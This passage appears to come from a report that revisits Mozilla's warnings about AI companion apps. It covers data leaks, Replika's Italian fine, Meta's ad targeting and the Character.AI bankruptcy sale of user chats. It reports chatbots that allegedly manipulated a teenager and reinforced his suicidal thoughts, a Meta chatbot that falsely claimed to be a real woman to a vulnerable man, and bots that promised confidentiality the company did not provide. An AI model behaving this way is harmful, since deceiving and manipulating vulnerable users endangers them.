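In October 2024, eight months after the report, the companion chatbot service Muah.ai revealed that a hacker had stolen a database of users' chats. Many of the chats were sexually explicit, according to Browning, and some users had written prompts about the sexual abuse of children. The database linked prompts to email addresses, many of which appeared to be personal accounts with people's real names. Muah.ai's administrator blamed competitors for the attack.

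A year later, the news site Cybernews reported that two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left data on more than 400,000 users exposed on the internet. The data included over 43 million messages, more than 600,000 images and videos, and purchase records showing that some people had spent as much as $18,000. It passed through a Kafka broker, a server that stores and distributes streams of records. The operators had put no access controls on the broker, so anyone who knew its address could read everything. Browning does not identify anyone who misused the data.

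The Chattee and GiMe data was much larger than the Muah.ai database but harder to use against a particular person. It apparently contained no names or email addresses, though a blackmailer could match its IP addresses and device identifiers with information from earlier breaches, a step the Muah.ai database did not require.

Both incidents support Caltrider's general concern about obscure companies holding very intimate material, but they give less support to Mozilla's way of measuring security. A stronger password would not have protected anyone on Chattee or GiMe, because the weakness was on the operators' own server, where the researchers could not see it. An app could have satisfied the researchers on all five of the Minimum Security Standards and still leaked its users' messages this way.

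Two incidents are also too few to show how often companion apps leak. Browning cites a count of 337 active, revenue-generating companion apps worldwide in 2025, 128 of which had launched that year. Some leaks may remain unknown, since outsiders discover some exposures only by chance.

### Consent and advertising

Italy's regulator, the Garante, made the clearest official finding against an app that Mozilla reviewed. In February 2023 it blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data after tests showed that the app did not verify ages or stop minors from using the chatbot. The AI Incident Database records this in a separate entry.

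The €5 million fine followed in 2025. Browning summarises the regulator's reasons:

- Luka had no appropriate legal basis for processing personal data and had not obtained valid, informed consent.
- It did not tell users clearly what data it collected, why, on what legal basis, or who received it.
- It had too few safeguards for sensitive or psychological information.
- It had no age verification, although it claimed that Replika was for adults.

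The Garante also ordered Luka to show all its Italian users an updated privacy policy, give them a simple way to exercise their rights, and submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate content.

The first two reasons closely match Mozilla's complaints that Replika did not explain its use of sensitive chats or ask for separate consent. But Mozilla did not predict this case, since the regulator had intervened three months before Mozilla first reviewed Replika. The fine is better understood as independent support for Mozilla's reading of Replika's policy, from an authority that could demand the answers Mozilla never got by email. Age checks, which prompted the Italian case, do not count towards Mozilla's warning label.

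Mozilla had mainly found chatbot makers sharing behavioural data rather than chats. The most important later event in advertising involved Meta, a much larger company than those chatbot makers. In October 2025, Browning reports, Meta became the first major company to announce that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalise advertisements. Someone who mentions a ski trip to a Meta chatbot might then see hotel advertisements on Facebook or Instagram.

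Meta said it would not use chatbot conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. Users in the United States cannot opt out of having their other conversations used. Targeting advertisements on Meta's own services is different from selling transcripts to outsiders, and the policy covers its chatbots in general, not only companions. Still, it shows that chat content is valuable to advertisers, and a small company under financial pressure could be tempted to reconsider a promise to keep chats out of advertising.

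### Harm to users

Caltrider had asked what would stop a chatbot from pushing someone towards self-harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company had used an emotionally manipulative chatbot to draw him into a sexually exploitative relationship and had reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The chatbot played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*.

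Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google settled Garcia's case, along with similar suits in other states. The court formally dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to Jones. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

These cases were more about child safety and product design than privacy. Garcia's central complaint was about what the chatbot wrote to her son, and it would have been just as serious if Character.AI had kept every message secret. The cases therefore support Mozilla's warning about vulnerable users but don't test most of its findings.

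In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging both violations of the state's consumer data law and harm to children. The attorney general claimed that the company's technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Jones adds that the attorney general also accused the company of using children's disclosures to improve its model and concealing this.

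Little evidence so far supports Caltrider's warning about an "evil person" using a chatbot to manipulate people. One death shows that a chatbot can mislead someone without such a person behind it. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems after a stroke, left home to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Browning presents the case as an example of the dangers of AI companions but does not suggest that anyone at Meta tried to lure him.

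Later research also gives mixed support to Rykov's claim about dependency and loneliness. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that AI companions could reduce loneliness as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and analysed more than three million conversations. The heaviest users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

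Both results Browning describes can be true. A chatbot may relieve loneliness for many people while the loneliest use it most, or while heavy use leaves some of them worse off. The OpenAI and MIT study could not establish whether loneliness or heavy use came first, and it covered ChatGPT, which was not designed as a companion. Rykov's statement was too sweeping, but there is now more reason to worry about heavy users than Mozilla had in 2024.

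### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under court supervision. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families had sued Character.AI over suicides or mental health harms, and that the lawsuits hastened its financial decline.

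Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as IP addresses, location-related metadata and risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

#### What users had agreed to

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, acknowledged that the policy allowed personal information to be transferred if the company was sold. But the Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted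 the company to document earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes.

Character.AI's own chatbots had given users a different impression. The Trustee quoted one that called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission, Smalley reports. Consumer groups testing the service had received a similar promise from a chatbot posing as a therapist. A court may give little weight to a reassurance that a language model made up, but users probably found it more persuasive than a legal document they had accepted months earlier.

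Mozilla worried mainly about data being sold for advertising, not in bankruptcy, but this case strengthens its argument for taking permissive policies seriously. A company may leave a data-transfer clause unused for years, then rely on it when it runs out of money. Smalley mentions the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe as another case in which personal data became an asset for sale.

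#### The states and the ombudsman

A coalition of 40 attorneys general entered the case two days after the bankruptcy filing. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since the 2024 lawsuit over Sewell's death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition warned that Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

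The Trustee and the states asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on sales of personal data, which only the judge can block. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman, but he later ordered the appointment. On 18 November the Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy specialist. *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's justice department (Nguyen, 2026), says her remit covers accounts, chats, AI-related assets and the running of the platform.

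#### The $10 million offer

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the previous day, to open the bidding for its consumer business with an offer of $10 million in cash. The buyer would also take on some of Character.AI's liabilities.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the signed contract depended on a court order allowing chats and account data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the service. Character.AI made promises in the contract about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these would expire when the sale closed. Smirks and Pangs did not commit in the contract to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

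Experts and officials differed on how much protection would remain after a sale. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the existing privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. Saubestre warned that some users might agree in return for incentives, and that detailed chats can identify a person even without a name. Saubestre thought users should at least have to opt in before their data went to a buyer. The attorneys general saw no meaningful limits on how the buyer could use, keep or resell the information.

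The coalition, by then 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed its objection on 20 November. It argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially chats they had written as minors and chats containing sensitive data. It also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting a conversation may not remove what a model has learned from it.

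The attorneys general cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models built with data it considered improperly obtained. In 2022, for example, it required WW International and Kurbo to destroy any models built with personal information collected from children under 13 through the Kurbo programme. Judge Shannon would need a reason to treat Character.AI's data the same way. Jones wants the sale paused until the court knows how the company built its models.

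#### The auction and the next hearing

Judge Shannon's latest reported ruling, in the week before the auction, approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Character.AI had asked to keep this secret, but then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The ruling let the auction start but did not authorise the transfer of anyone's chats.

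Smirks and Pangs won with a much higher bid, which Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

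Character.AI also said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or their data to Smirks and Pangs. It denied that the transfer was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", saying that the new owner would run the service and people would keep their characters and chat histories. That is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, but it does not explain why the company could not ask adults for their consent first.

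Excluding minors' accounts partly meets the states' most urgent objection. As worded, the exclusion may not cover chats that people wrote as children if they have since turned 18, and the company could easily miss children who registered with a false age. Adults' conversations about their health or sex lives would still transfer, as would the AI models. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether the contract's terms on consent and liability had changed. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale, and Shannon was due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.
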